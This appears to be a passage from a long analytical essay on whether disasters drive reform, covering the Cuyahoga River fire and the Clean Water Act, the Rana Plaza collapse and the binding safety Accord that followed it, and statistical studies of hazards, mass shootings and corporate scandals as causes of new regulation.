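Local concern had grown before the fire. The campaign to save Lake Erie, into which the Cuyahoga flows, began in 1964, and a year later a car dealer named David Blaushild delivered more than 200,000 letters and signatures to a federal conference on the lake. In November 1968 Cleveland voters approved $100 million in bonds to clean up the river, by two to one. That year, federal spending and loans for water purification and pollution control came to $190 million nationwide. But the bond money was mainly for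 sewers and debris removal, and would not have stopped factories from discharging waste directly into the river.

The river may also have been past its worst, as Downs's cycle would predict. Fires had become much less frequent since the early 1950s, and Adler suspects that water quality was lowest around the time of the 1952 fire, though he admits good data are scarce. But the improvement was small, and a federal report in October 1968 still listed the Cuyahoga among the most polluted rivers in the country.

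National concern had also grown, helped by *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, and then by a much larger accident. On 28 January 1969 an oil well blew out under a drilling platform off Santa Barbara, California, releasing roughly three million gallons of oil or more. The oil blackened beaches and killed thousands of seabirds. Unlike the Cuyahoga fire, the spill had every feature in Birkland's definition, and reporters had weeks to film it. In April 1970 Congress made polluters liable for the cost of cleaning up oil spills. It had been considering such a rule since the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, so the Santa Barbara spill probably hastened the law more than it inspired it. Because of the spill, magazine editors already had an environmental crisis to write about when the Cuyahoga burned in June 1969, and they could use the fire as another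 example.

### Whether the fire caused the Clean Water Act

Congress would probably have passed something like the 1972 act without the fire, so the fire probably did not cause it. Congress called the act the *Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1972* because it rewrote a 1948 law, which Congress had already revised in 1956, 1965, 1966 and 1970. Members had introduced bills on water pollution in all but six sessions since 1886.

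The main argument for the new law was that the old one did not work. Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's leading sponsor, made this argument when he opened the Senate debate on 2 November 1971 (Congressional Record, *Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1971*, 1971). Under the existing system, states set quality standards for each body of water, and officials had to link a polluter to a breach of those standards. More than four years after the deadline, only 27 of 54 states and territories had fully approved standards. The enforcement procedure from 1948 had led to just one court case in over two decades. Muskie's bill would instead limit what each factory or sewage plant could discharge, so officials would no longer have to prove what the discharge did to the river.

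Muskie began with examples of the harm: raw sewage in the Potomac, mercury in the Detroit River, ten million fish dead in a Florida bay in one day, and an oil spill off Massachusetts. The Cuyahoga was not among them, although Stokes had told Muskie's subcommittee about the fire eighteen months earlier. If the fire had been the main reason for the bill, it would have been an obvious example to start with.

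The delay between the fire and the law is also evidence against a direct effect, but weaker evidence than it first appears. The act became law on 18 October 1972, more than three years after the fire and well outside the two years in which Birkland usually looks for effects. But most of New York's factory laws also came long after the Triangle fire, because a commission kept the subject in the news. Muskie's committee did similar work, holding 33 days of hearings with 171 witnesses over two years. According to Congressional Record's *Amendment of Federal Water Pollution Control Act* (1972), House and Senate negotiators then met 39 times to settle the details, which included $18 billion for sewage treatment. President Nixon vetoed the bill, and Congress overrode him, as Muskie recalled in Congressional Record's *Water Pollution* (1976). Very little of that effort depended on the fire, which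 lasted half an hour. Circle of Blue's *Voices from the Past Debating the Clean Water Act* quotes Howard Baker, a Republican senator, as saying he had spent more time on environmental legislation than on any other subject since he entered Congress in 1967.

The fire more plausibly hastened a change already under way. Adler calls it a "catalyst", and his best evidence concerns enforcement. In August 1969 the Interior Department threatened six industrial firms with prosecution under the 1965 law, including two steelmakers on the Cuyahoga. From October to the following April, the Justice Department brought 66 prosecutions under the Refuse Act of 1899, which banned dumping waste in navigable waters. Federal officials had rarely used that law against polluters, even after the Supreme Court confirmed in 1966 that it covered oil.

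This enforcement may have helped the 1972 act indirectly. Companies complained about prosecutions under an 1899 law, and Adler suggests that some may have preferred a new statute with clearer rules, though he considers the evidence ambiguous. It is also unclear how much of the enforcement resulted from the fire. Four days after the fire, the *Press* covered a federal report that criticised delays in cleaning up Lake Erie, but officials had probably written most of the report before the river burned. The prosecutions were nationwide, and pressure for better pollution control had been building for years. The fire may have hastened some of them, but it would be mostly guesswork to claim that it hastened the act itself.

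The fire's clearest role is as a story people later told to explain the law. In 2001 Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in a Supreme Court dissent that Congress had passed the 1972 act in response to the fire and similar events. Politicians and campaigners have repeated similar accounts on many anniversaries. Much of the decline in fires came before 1969, and factory closures account for some of the later improvement. But the story is easy to believe, partly because accumulated pollution in the river has not caught fire since 1969, so the fire, the law and the clean-up seem to form a neat sequence.

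The story of the fire may still have had political effects after the Clean Water Act passed in 1972. It gives the act's defenders a one-sentence reason to keep it, and few people could find such a reason in the details of discharge permits. This could help a law survive after the public loses interest, but nobody has shown that the story stopped any particular attempt to weaken the act.

Adler has his own reason to correct the story, because he is sceptical of federal regulation and argues that states, cities and private lawsuits might have cleaned up the water without it. His account of the fire is reliable, and Stradling and Stradling confirm most of it, but the law could still have been a good idea even though the legend used to support it is false. Adler's own evidence from Ohio shows why a national law was attractive. The chairman of the state's water pollution board could not recall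 the board ever fining a polluter or revoking a permit. Adler also acknowledges that no city could be sure others on Lake Erie would stop polluting if it did.

### How a slow harm acquires an event

For a slow harm to produce a focusing event, there needs to be a physical incident people can picture, a public already inclined to find it intolerable, and someone to present it to them. The amount of damage matters much less. The Cuyahoga fire of 1969 is the famous one, although the fires of 1912 and 1952 did more damage.

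When the *Plain Dealer* printed the photograph on its front page in 1952, it led to a local argument about fire safety. Seventeen years later, the same photograph appeared in *Time* and helped make the river a national symbol, so the picture alone was not enough to give the river that status. In 1952 it had reached readers in an industrial city, and no national magazine had interpreted it for the rest of the country. Public attitudes had also changed by 1969, so the comparison can't show whether they mattered more than the presentation.

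The Buffalo River in New York State, which also caught fire in the 1960s, is a better test of how much presentation matters. Americans cared about pollution as much there as in Cleveland, and a burning river was just as easy to picture. But no widely read article with a memorable photograph covered the Buffalo River fire, and few people outside the region remember it. Luck therefore plays a large part in which example becomes the symbol.

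Reformers can influence how an event is presented, as Stokes did, but they can't easily produce a visible event. Oil on a river occasionally burns, whereas lead from petrol built up in children's blood without giving photographers anything comparable. Reformers also have little control in the short run over how receptive the public is. In Cleveland, winning public support took years of campaigning over Lake Erie, and voters had approved the clean-up money seven months before the fire.

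## Rana Plaza and reform across national borders

Rana Plaza, a nine-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed on 24 April 2013. Most of the victims made clothes for companies based in Europe and North America. No legislature had authority over everyone who contributed to the deaths, whereas the US Congress could overrule Ohio when the state failed to control the factories on the Cuyahoga. Within weeks of the collapse, many of the companies signed a safety contract with trade unions, but none of their home countries required them by law to look for dangers at their suppliers until France did so in 2017.

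### The cracks and the order to return

Sohel Rana, the building's owner, was a local leader in the governing party's youth wing. The architect had planned the building for shops and offices, but Rana added upper floors without a proper permit. Garment factories moved in with heavy machinery and diesel generators.

On 23 April large cracks appeared, and a television channel broadcast pictures of them. An engineer called the building unsafe, and the bank and shops on the lower floors closed. Rana told reporters there was no danger, and a local official agreed. The factories had urgent orders to finish, according to *Ten Years After Rana Plaza* (2023), a report by BIGD, a research institute in Dhaka. Managers told the workers to return the next morning, and at one factory they reportedly threatened to withhold a month's pay from anyone who refused. Shortly before nine o'clock, after a power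 cut, the generators started and the building collapsed. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, puts the death toll at 1,134, while other counts range from 1,132 to 1,138. About 2,500 people were injured.

Bangladesh already had a building code and a labour law, but officials barely enforced them. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) reports that inspectors announced their visits in advance and could wait up to three years before returning to a factory where they had found violations. Foreign buyers' auditors had also visited two of the factories in Rana Plaza, but the organisation behind the audits later said its system did not cover building safety.

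### Why the Tazreen fire was not enough

Five months earlier, on 24 November 2012, a fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory near Dhaka had killed 112 people. *14 years on, Tazreen factory fire trial yet to finish recording testimony* (2026) summarises the criminal charges. The building had no emergency exit, and guards allegedly told workers that the alarm was a drill, sent them back to their floors and locked the gate.

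Before Rana Plaza collapsed, unions and labour campaigners had drafted a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh that would take effect once four companies had signed. The American clothing company PVH signed in March 2012 and the German retailer Tchibo that September, but the agreement still lacked the necessary signatures when the building collapsed. By the middle of May 2013, dozens of companies had committed to a revised version.

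The most obvious reason is that ten times as many people died at Rana Plaza as at Tazreen. The search for survivors also lasted until 13 May, and rescuers pulled a woman out alive on the 17th day, so the disaster was still in the news while campaigners were negotiating with the companies. A second disaster was also harder to dismiss as an exception. After Tazreen, Walmart had said that a supplier used the factory without permission, and a government report had blamed unidentified saboteurs. Rana Plaza helped the safety agreement in roughly the way WorldCom helped Sarbanes's bill. Both came soon after a similar failure, when a proposal was ready but did not yet have enough support.

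### Blame and authority in different countries

Bangladesh's parliament came closest to being a body the public could both blame and expect to pass laws. It had authority over the building, the factories and the inspectors. But garments made up about four-fifths of the country's exports, some members of parliament owned garment factories, and foreign buyers could move their orders elsewhere if costs rose.

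European and North American legislatures could regulate the brands, but they could not send inspectors into a building near Dhaka, and the victims' families could not vote in their elections. The brands could say they owned none of the factories and had broken no law, while the factory owners could blame the brands for low prices and short deadlines. Both causal stories were partly true, and both implied that someone in another country should act.

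Campaigners focused on the brands because they had reputations to protect and could make factories carry out repairs by threatening to stop buying from them. A little-known company that supplied unbranded clothing had much less to fear from bad publicity. *Reputation and (un)fair trade* (Koenig and Poncet, 2019) cites research by Ahlquist and Mosley which found that companies with more public exposure, such as those with larger sales, were more likely to join one of the safety programmes that followed the collapse.

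### The Accord and the Alliance

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a five-year contract between clothing companies and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 companies eventually signed. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards.

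Independent engineers inspected the roughly 1,600 factories that supplied the signatories and published their reports. Each factory then had to follow a repair plan, and the signatories had to stop buying from any that refused. Companies paid for the programme in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. They also had to agree terms that let their suppliers afford the repairs. But Bossavie and colleagues report that the factories themselves paid for most of the work, while buyers kept pressing them to lower their prices.

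The arbitration clause made the Accord unusual. If the steering committee could not resolve a dispute, the unions could take a company to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the decision. The clause partly solved the problem of jurisdiction, because a German retailer could be liable in Germany for ignoring a dangerous staircase in Dhaka. The unions brought two cases in 2016, and both companies settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers.

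Several large American retailers refused to sign, partly because they feared lawsuits at home. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target. The Alliance also inspected factories, but it included no unions as parties and its members made fewer binding commitments.

| | Accord | Alliance | Bangladesh's labour law, as amended in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
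| **Who took on duties** | Companies, in a contract with unions | Companies, in an agreement with one another | Employers |
| **Enforcement** | Arbitration, with decisions that courts could enforce | Mostly the members' own decisions | Government inspectors and labour courts |
| **Coverage** | Factories that supplied the signatories | Factories that supplied the members | Factories across the country |
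| **Duration** | Five years, followed by new agreements | Five years | Until parliament changes it |

### A contract compared with a statute

The Accord took effect much faster than a law could have. New York's commission took two years to produce most of its factory laws, while the Accord's engineers were inspecting buildings within a year. Factory owners also could not stop it by lobbying parliament, at least at first.

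The contract's main weakness was its limited coverage. Large factories often passed work to smaller ones that had no direct dealings with foreign buyers. Bossavie and colleagues cite an estimate that 54 per cent of Bangladesh's garment factories in 2015 were unregistered subcontractors of this kind. The contract also did nothing for workers in other industries. In July 2021 more than 50 people died in a fire at a food factory outside Dhaka that foreign clothing companies had no reason to inspect. Survivors said that an exit had been locked.

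The contract and the statute also depended on each other, because the statute gave the brands a standard to enforce and the brands supplied pressure that the state's inspectors lacked. According to the International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards*, the brands' oversight included enforcing the safety amendments that Bangladesh made to its labour law in 2013.

A contract also expires, so its supporters have to renegotiate it every few years. A shorter agreement replaced the Accord in 2018, but a Bangladeshi court had ordered the Accord to wind down its work in the country after a factory owner sued. In 2020 a new body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Factory owners, who had no seats on the Accord's committee, hold a third of the seats on the council's board, alongside brands and unions. Their cooperation may help the council last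 longer, but their seats also give them a say in how strictly their own factories are inspected.

The companies' own obligations now come from the International Accord, which they and the unions agreed in 2021 and have since extended to Pakistan. Its 2023 version had an initial term that ended in October 2026 and a clause renewing it for three more years. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and some of its members set up a smaller programme called Nirapon.

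### What governments did

Bangladesh amended its labour law in July 2013 to require factories with at least 50 workers to set up safety committees of workers and managers. The government also stopped giving employers the names of workers who applied to register a union, a practice that had made those workers easy to dismiss. A union still needed 30 per cent of a factory's workers as members to register, until parliament lowered the threshold to 20 per cent in 2018.

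In December 2013 the government raised the lowest minimum wage for garment workers by 77 per cent, from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month (about $68). Protesters had asked for 9,500. Bossavie and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of garment workers had been earning less than the new minimum, so this large increase would have affected few of them.

The United States responded in June 2013 by suspending Bangladesh from a programme that let poorer countries export some goods to America without paying duty. The main American union federation had sought this since 2007. The programme excluded garments and covered less than 1 per cent of Bangladesh's exports to the United States, so the suspension was mostly a rebuke. The European Union had much more leverage because it admitted Bangladeshi clothes duty-free, but it kept that access and negotiated a joint plan on labour standards with Bangladesh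 and the ILO.

### Compensation and the criminal trials

The brands had no clear legal duty to compensate the victims, so campaigners asked them for donations. An ILO-led fund reached its $30 million target only in June 2015, after more than two years of pressure on the companies. *শ্রমিক হত্যার বিচার ১৩ বছরেও হয়নি* (2026), a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, says the fund helped 2,889 injured workers and families of the dead. Many survivors still cannot work. Ajker Patrika's *১৩ বছর পরও রানা প্লাজার ক্ষত অমলিন* (2026) describes a woman who spent about 18 hours under the rubble and five years in treatment. She received 34,000 taka from the government, roughly $430 at the time, and about twice as much from other donors.

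The murder trial has lasted far longer than the Triangle owners' trial, which ended within nine months of the fire. Investigators took two years to bring charges against Rana and 40 others, and an appeal by seven of the accused then halted the case for about five years. Testimony began in January 2022. By April 2026, when Rana was the only defendant in jail, the court had heard 145 of 594 witnesses, according to Prothom Alo. Hearing the rest at that pace would take another 13 years, though the prosecutor said he needed only a few more important witnesses before closing arguments.

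Two other cases are unfinished. Ajker Patrika's *রানা প্লাজা ধস* (2026) reported in April that no witness had yet testified in the case over breaches of the building code. On 1 September a court was due to give its verdict in a corruption case over the building but decided to hear the arguments again, according to BSS's *Court to hear arguments afresh in Rana Plaza corruption case* (2026). Rana's one reported conviction came in 2017, when a judge sentenced him to three years for income he could not account for, as Associated Press' *Bangladesh jails owner of building that collapsed in 2013* reports.

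The Tazreen trial is even slower. By November 2026 only 19 of 104 witnesses had testified, and the factory's owner was free on bail. Bangladesh's courts have therefore done little to deter other owners, which makes inspections more important.

### Whether factories became safer

By its own count, the Accord had seen about 85 per cent of the hazards from its first inspections repaired by 2018. The Alliance reported 93 per cent when it closed. New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found in December 2015 that only eight of 3,425 factories had passed a final inspection. The figures differ partly because of timing, but they also measure different things. A factory could replace its doors and wiring but still fail its final inspection because it lacked a sprinkler system. Such repairs probably saved lives, but collapses on the scale of Rana Plaza are so rare that the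 lack of another one since 2013 is weak evidence that they did.

Boudreau ran the best-controlled study, though it covers only one part of the reforms, the requirement for safety committees. The Alliance was about to start enforcing this requirement, and she arranged for it to begin with a random half of 84 factories, which together employed nearly 92,000 people. The Alliance trained committee members and monitored the factories for six months. Compliance rose by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the other half, mainly because the committees met more often and checked for more risks. An index of physical safety and awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations.

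In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers who sought medical care fell by 15 to 16 per cent. Recorded injuries rose slightly, probably because workers became more willing to report minor ones. Boudreau found no loss of wages or jobs. However, poorly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. The difference in the safety index was no longer statistically significant at the last visit, nine or ten months after the study began.

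These gains are small, and the study could not measure deaths or severe injuries because they were too rare. The law had required the committees since 2013, but four years later enforcement by foreign buyers could still noticeably increase compliance, so the statute alone had not been enough.

### Wages and working conditions

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, estimate that the combined response to Rana Plaza improved working conditions by 0.80 standard deviations and raised wages by about 10 per cent. To test whether factories paid for better conditions by cutting wages, they compared garment workers with other workers before and after the collapse, in districts with many export factories and in districts with few.

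Their 2020 working paper, which used the same six rounds of the national labour force survey, was much less encouraging. In it they compared garment workers with a weighted mix of other industries whose earlier trends were similar. Conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but women's wages went from 20 per cent above those in the comparison industries in 2013 to 25 per cent below them by 2016. Heath (2024) relied on the later paper's result in telling an audience that the reforms had raised both wages and conditions. The later design is probably better because it can also allow for changes that affected garment workers throughout the country. But because the estimated effect on wages changes sign with the comparison group, it deserves less confidence than an estimate from a randomised experiment.

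The improvement in conditions is more certain because it appears in both versions, but it provides little evidence about whether buildings were safer. The working paper's index combined sick leave, maternity leave, injuries, dangerous conditions and abuse. The survey asked about the last three only from 2013, so the researchers had one quarter of data on them from before the collapse. BIGD found in 2023 that women in the industry still faced low pay, sexual harassment and restrictions on forming unions.

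### Whether buyers left Bangladesh

Critics worried that the reforms would drive away the jobs they were meant to improve. *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, lists multinationals leaving Bangladesh among the results of the outcry.

French customs records partly support this. Koenig and Poncet (2021), in *The effect of the Rana Plaza collapse on multinational firms' imports*, studied the 29 international retailers that campaigners and the press had linked to factories in the building. After the collapse, these retailers' imports from Bangladesh into France fell by 37 per cent on average relative to those of other importers. Their total imports did not fall, because they bought more from countries closer to France, such as Portugal, Morocco and Turkey. This suggests that the retailers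 moved orders to protect their reputations, since a consumer boycott would probably have reduced their total imports too.

But Koenig and Poncet point out in *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices* that total French clothing imports from Bangladesh kept rising, so other buyers more than replaced the lost orders. The working paper also found no relative decline among companies that had joined the Accord or the Alliance but had no link to the building. The safety programmes therefore don't seem to have driven buyers away, but being named in the scandal did. This is a problem for reform that relies on reputation, because a brand can escape the bad publicity by moving its orders and leaving the workers behind. The Accord's drafters had anticipated this and required every company that signed to keep up its orders from its main factories in Bangladesh for the first two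 years, as long as the business remained commercially viable.

### From the collapse to due-diligence law

A due-diligence law requires a company to look for serious harms in its supply chain and act on what it finds. Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 required large companies only to publish a statement on forced labour, and a company could comply by stating that it had taken no steps against it.

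France went further in March 2017 with a "duty of vigilance" law covering companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment, including at their regular suppliers. A court can order a company to improve its plan, and victims can sue if a proper plan would have prevented their injuries. The Constitutional Council struck out the law's fines because it found the obligations too vague to justify punishment.

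The link to Rana Plaza is fairly strong in France. Members of parliament introduced the first bill in November 2013, less than seven months after the collapse, and cited the disaster to explain why the bill was necessary. But the UN Human Rights Council had endorsed guidelines in 2011 that called on companies to carry out this kind of due diligence, so the collapse gave campaigners a powerful example for a proposal they already had.

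The collapse had much less influence on Germany's law of 2021. In 2016 the government had asked large companies to adopt due diligence voluntarily, with a target of half of them doing so by 2020. Surveys found that fewer than a fifth had done so, and the governing parties had already promised to legislate if the voluntary approach failed. In Kingdon's terms the survey result was an indicator, and the deadline made it hard to ignore. German campaigners could also point to another disaster, a fire in September 2012 that killed more than 250 people at a factory in Karachi whose main customer was the German discount chain KiK. In Switzerland, where the public had heard the same news about Rana Plaza, a proposal to make companies liable for harm abroad won a narrow majority of votes in 2020 but failed because most cantons rejected it.

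The European Union adopted its own directive in 2024. It was to apply to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million, and would have let victims sue under common European rules. Eleven years after Rana Plaza, the directive's supporters still mentioned it often, but national laws had become a more immediate reason to act, because companies operating in several countries wanted a single set of rules.

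The EU began scaling back the directive before any company had to comply with it. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying it, mainly to reduce costs for European firms, and in April the EU postponed the first deadline by a year. The final changes, approved by the EU in early 2026, limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and turnover above €1.5 billion. They also drop the common rules on liability and delay compliance until July 2029. Separately, Germany's cabinet approved a bill in September 2025 to end the reporting requirement and most of the fines in Germany's own law.

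This resembles Coffee's regulatory sine curve, except that the EU cut back the directive before anyone had enforced it. A long delay between adoption and enforcement gives companies time to lobby before any victim has benefited from the law. The Accord had no such delay. It is also the reform most plausibly caused by Rana Plaza, since the agreement had only two signatories before the collapse and dozens three weeks later.

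## How often disasters and scandals lead to reform

The Triangle fire, Enron and Rana Plaza are famous partly because new rules followed them. People who judge from such cases alone will overestimate how much disasters drive reform, because these cases exclude disasters that led to no reform and reforms that no disaster preceded. Several research teams have tried to avoid this bias by collecting events first and then checking what governments did.

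### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose a researcher observes 1,000 two-year periods in various countries, and 100 of those periods begin with a major disaster. Suppose also that disasters have no effect, so legislatures pass a protective law in 10 per cent of periods whether or not they begin with a disaster.

| | New protective law | No new law |
|---|---|---|
| **Major disaster** | 10 | 90 |
| **No major disaster** | 90 | 810 |

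A book about disasters that changed the law would cover the ten cases in the top left. Each would have victims, public anger and a statute soon afterwards, so the disaster would seem to have caused the law, even though all ten laws would have passed anyway. If disasters instead doubled the chance of a law, to 20 per cent, the book would cover twenty cases, but each would look much the same. Ten of the twenty laws would still have passed without the disaster, and readers couldn't tell which ten from the timing.

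Starting with a law and looking for the event that caused it creates a similar problem. If serious floods hit a country at random, once every two years on average, then about 63 per cent of its laws on any subject, even copyright, will be passed within two years after a serious flood. A historian looking for the event behind a flood law will therefore usually find a recent flood, even if the flood did not cause the law.

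Detailed histories can partly get around this by showing what was blocking a bill and who changed position after the event. But they can't show how often events have this effect. To find that out, researchers need to choose cases without knowing the outcome and compare them with places or periods where no such event happened.

### Natural hazards and national policy

The broadest study, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), examined whether 85 countries improved their policies on disaster risk after unusually bad years. It measured policy using governments' ratings of their own progress under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 United Nations agreement. Governments scored themselves from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive) on 22 activities, including early warning, public education and preparedness. The study compared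 each country's average score for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015.

The study measured exposure by comparing the number of hazard events, deaths, people affected and economic losses in 2007–2011 with each country's own long-term average. Its database of 10,976 events goes back to 1970 and serves mostly to establish those averages, so the study did not track whether reform followed each disaster.

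Most countries reported progress. Scores rose in 63 of them, although the average rise was only 0.15 to 0.25 points, depending on the policy area. But countries with unusually frequent or severe hazards did not improve more than the others. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, and remained so after the team controlled for national income, hazard type and starting scores.

Chile and Japan show how much countries varied. Economic losses reached about 5.5 times the 30-year average in Chile and 3.4 times in Japan, where the 2011 earthquake and tsunami also caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Chile's score then rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the sample, while Japan's did not change. Yet Japan replaced its nuclear safety regulator in 2012, a major reform that the scores apparently did not reflect.

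Another weakness of the scores is that officials were grading their own governments. Nohrstedt and colleagues reply that countries gained nothing from high scores and so had little reason to inflate them, but officials also had little reason to grade carefully. The timing is a bigger concern, because the study measured hazards and the starting level of policy over the same years. If a flood in 2008 led to a new law in 2009, the law would raise the country's score for the first period and make its later progress look smaller. The study could therefore miss the fastest reforms, which are the ones the policy window idea predicts.

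The results are good evidence that a run of bad years does not generally lead governments to improve disaster policy broadly. They are much weaker evidence about whether a single catastrophe can lead to a specific law.

### What cities do after disasters

Cities might respond more readily than national governments because residents can pressure local officials directly. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) matched 673 hazard events with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. For each measure, it covered disasters in the surrounding region during the previous five years.

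Almost half of the measures (47 per cent) dealt with a type of hazard that had recently struck the region. But the disasters may not have prompted these measures, since a city on a flood plain would build flood defences whether or not it had flooded lately. Once the team allowed for city size, national institutions and the time since the last disaster, the number of disasters no longer predicted how many measures of this kind a city took. Cities with more frequent disasters did take fewer measures against other hazards, so cities may prepare for the type of disaster they last had and neglect other types.

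Economic damage mattered more than deaths, which had few effects. Cities with greater losses tended to take more measures against the same hazard in countries that had stable politics and appointed officials on merit, but not in countries that scored low on these qualities. Cities in the low-scoring countries may have lacked the means to act.

The cities reported their plans voluntarily to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data, so cities that did nothing are probably underrepresented. Many of the measures were plans or construction projects rather than laws.

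### Public concern without climate laws

Research on climate policy shows more directly how public concern can rise without leading to legislation. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) reviews studies which found that floods in Germany strengthened people's belief in climate change and that floods and heatwaves in England and Wales made people see it as a greater risk. But it also cites a 2024 study by Wappenhans and colleagues, which found that mainstream European parties did not pay more attention to the environment after severe weather. Green parties did, but only briefly. Another study it cites compared 15 extreme weather events and found that communities that changed their policies mostly prepared for the next event and did little to cut emissions.

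Galanis and his co-authors give the example of 1990, when eight major storms struck Western Europe. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more climate-related disasters that year than usual. Over the next decade, these four countries passed fewer laws to cut emissions than twelve of their neighbours. They use this example to illustrate their theory that reconstruction uses up money and political effort, and do not claim that it proves the theory.

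The comparison is a weak illustration. The two groups had identical records before 1990 only because none of the sixteen countries had passed any such laws, so those records do not show which countries would have passed more laws without the storms. Counting laws also gives a minor measure the same weight as a major one. Finland introduced the world's first carbon tax in 1990 and Denmark adopted one two years later, so a count that made these countries look slow to act on climate change would be misleading.

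### Mass shootings and American gun laws

Mass shootings are in some ways a better test, because they are sudden, their location is hard to predict, and fifty state legislatures can respond to them under broadly similar constitutions. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found that a single mass shooting led to 15 per cent more gun bills in the state over the following year. The increase was larger when the shooting received more news coverage. Mass shootings cause a small share of American gun deaths, so they influence legislators far more per death than other homicides do.

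Luca and colleagues found that where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. They found no significant effect on enacted laws that tightened restrictions, and no significant effect on enacted laws of either kind where Democrats controlled the legislature.

Both parties can treat the same shooting as proof that the law has failed. People who think the killer got a gun too easily see stricter gun control as the remedy, while those who think the victims had no way to defend themselves want to let more people carry guns in more places. In Stone's terms, these are competing causal stories, and the majority party can enact the remedy that follows from its own story.

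A doubling may be a small change in absolute terms, since a state that usually passes one such law a year would need to pass only one more. Shootings can also lead to stricter laws even when a study finds no significant effect. Within a month of the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The same law also allowed some school employees to carry guns.

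Florida's law is better known than a similar bill that failed in Texas. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde in 2022, Texas legislators proposed raising the minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles to 21. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) describes how two Republicans unexpectedly helped the bill out of committee before it died. Someone who had heard only about Florida would overestimate how likely a school shooting is to lead to reform.

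### Whether legislators change their votes

Chen and Kappelman tested whether a mass shooting changes the local legislator's position on gun control. They scored 264 California legislators' support for gun control between −1 and 1, based on their votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022 and a ranking of how restrictive each bill was. The ranking came from the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control. Chen and Kappelman then compared how scores changed among legislators whose districts had a mass shooting and those whose districts did not.

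Support for gun control fell by 0.023 points in the affected districts, with a standard error of 0.066. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.11, which rules out a large average shift in either direction but not a modest one. Adding five more states, for a total of 1,864 legislators and 28 shootings, produced a similar result. On average, legislators from affected districts did not write or co-sponsor more gun bills either.

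Some individual shootings seemed to move legislators, but in both directions. With 28 shootings, one or two would appear statistically significant by chance alone, so these estimates should be treated with caution.

When Chen and Kappelman interviewed five current or former California legislators who had represented districts with a shooting, however, most believed they had responded to it, for example by introducing bills. One of the five, a Republican, recalled that the party had personally ordered them to keep quiet about gun control and warned that speaking out would hurt them at the next election. The legislators may have described their efforts accurately, since a Democrat who already voted for every gun control bill could not shift further by voting for one more. But politicians' memories of how a tragedy changed them are clearly poor evidence that it changed their votes.

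Shootings produce more bills in a state, but the legislators closest to them introduce no more bills than others do. This may be because news of a shooting reaches the whole state and prompts legislators everywhere to introduce bills. The state's total would then rise, but Chen and Kappelman's method compares districts, so it can't detect a response that all legislators share.

### Two centuries of corporate scandals

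*Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2017) covered a much longer period. Hail and colleagues searched newspapers and histories in 26 countries for the years 1800 to 2015 and identified 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations. A scandal counted only if it caused a public outcry, and most involved accounting, fraud or other harm to investors. The regulations ranged from statutes to accounting standards. The final version was published in 2018 as a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before there were results. This makes it less likely that the researchers kept changing the analysis until a pattern appeared.

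They tested for what economists call Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past helps to predict the other, over and above what the other's own past already predicts. In simplified form, their model for regulation was:

$$\Pr(R_t = 1) = f\left(a + b\,\bar{S} + c\,\bar{R} + \text{controls}\right)$$

Here $R_t$ equals 1 if a country adopted at least one new regulation in year $t$. $\bar{S}$ is the share of the previous three years in which the country had a scandal, $\bar{R}$ is the share in which it adopted a regulation, and $f$ is a function that turns the total into a probability. If $b$ is positive, scandals help to predict regulation. A second model, with scandals and regulation swapped, was used to test whether regulation helps to predict scandals.

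Both turned out to be true, as the estimated probabilities show.

| | Chance of a new regulation this year | Chance of a new scandal this year |
|---|---|---|
| **No scandal in the last three years** | 16% | 16% |
| **A scandal in each of the last three years** | 22% | 52% |
| **No regulation in the last three years** | 15% | 21% |
| **A regulation in each of the last three years** | 31% | 35% |

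The chance of a new regulation was 6 percentage points higher after three years of scandals. If the whole difference was causal, about a quarter of those regulations (6 out of 22) would not have come that year without the scandals. Earlier regulation predicted new regulation better than scandals did, so much of the rule-making was probably routine work by bodies that were already active.

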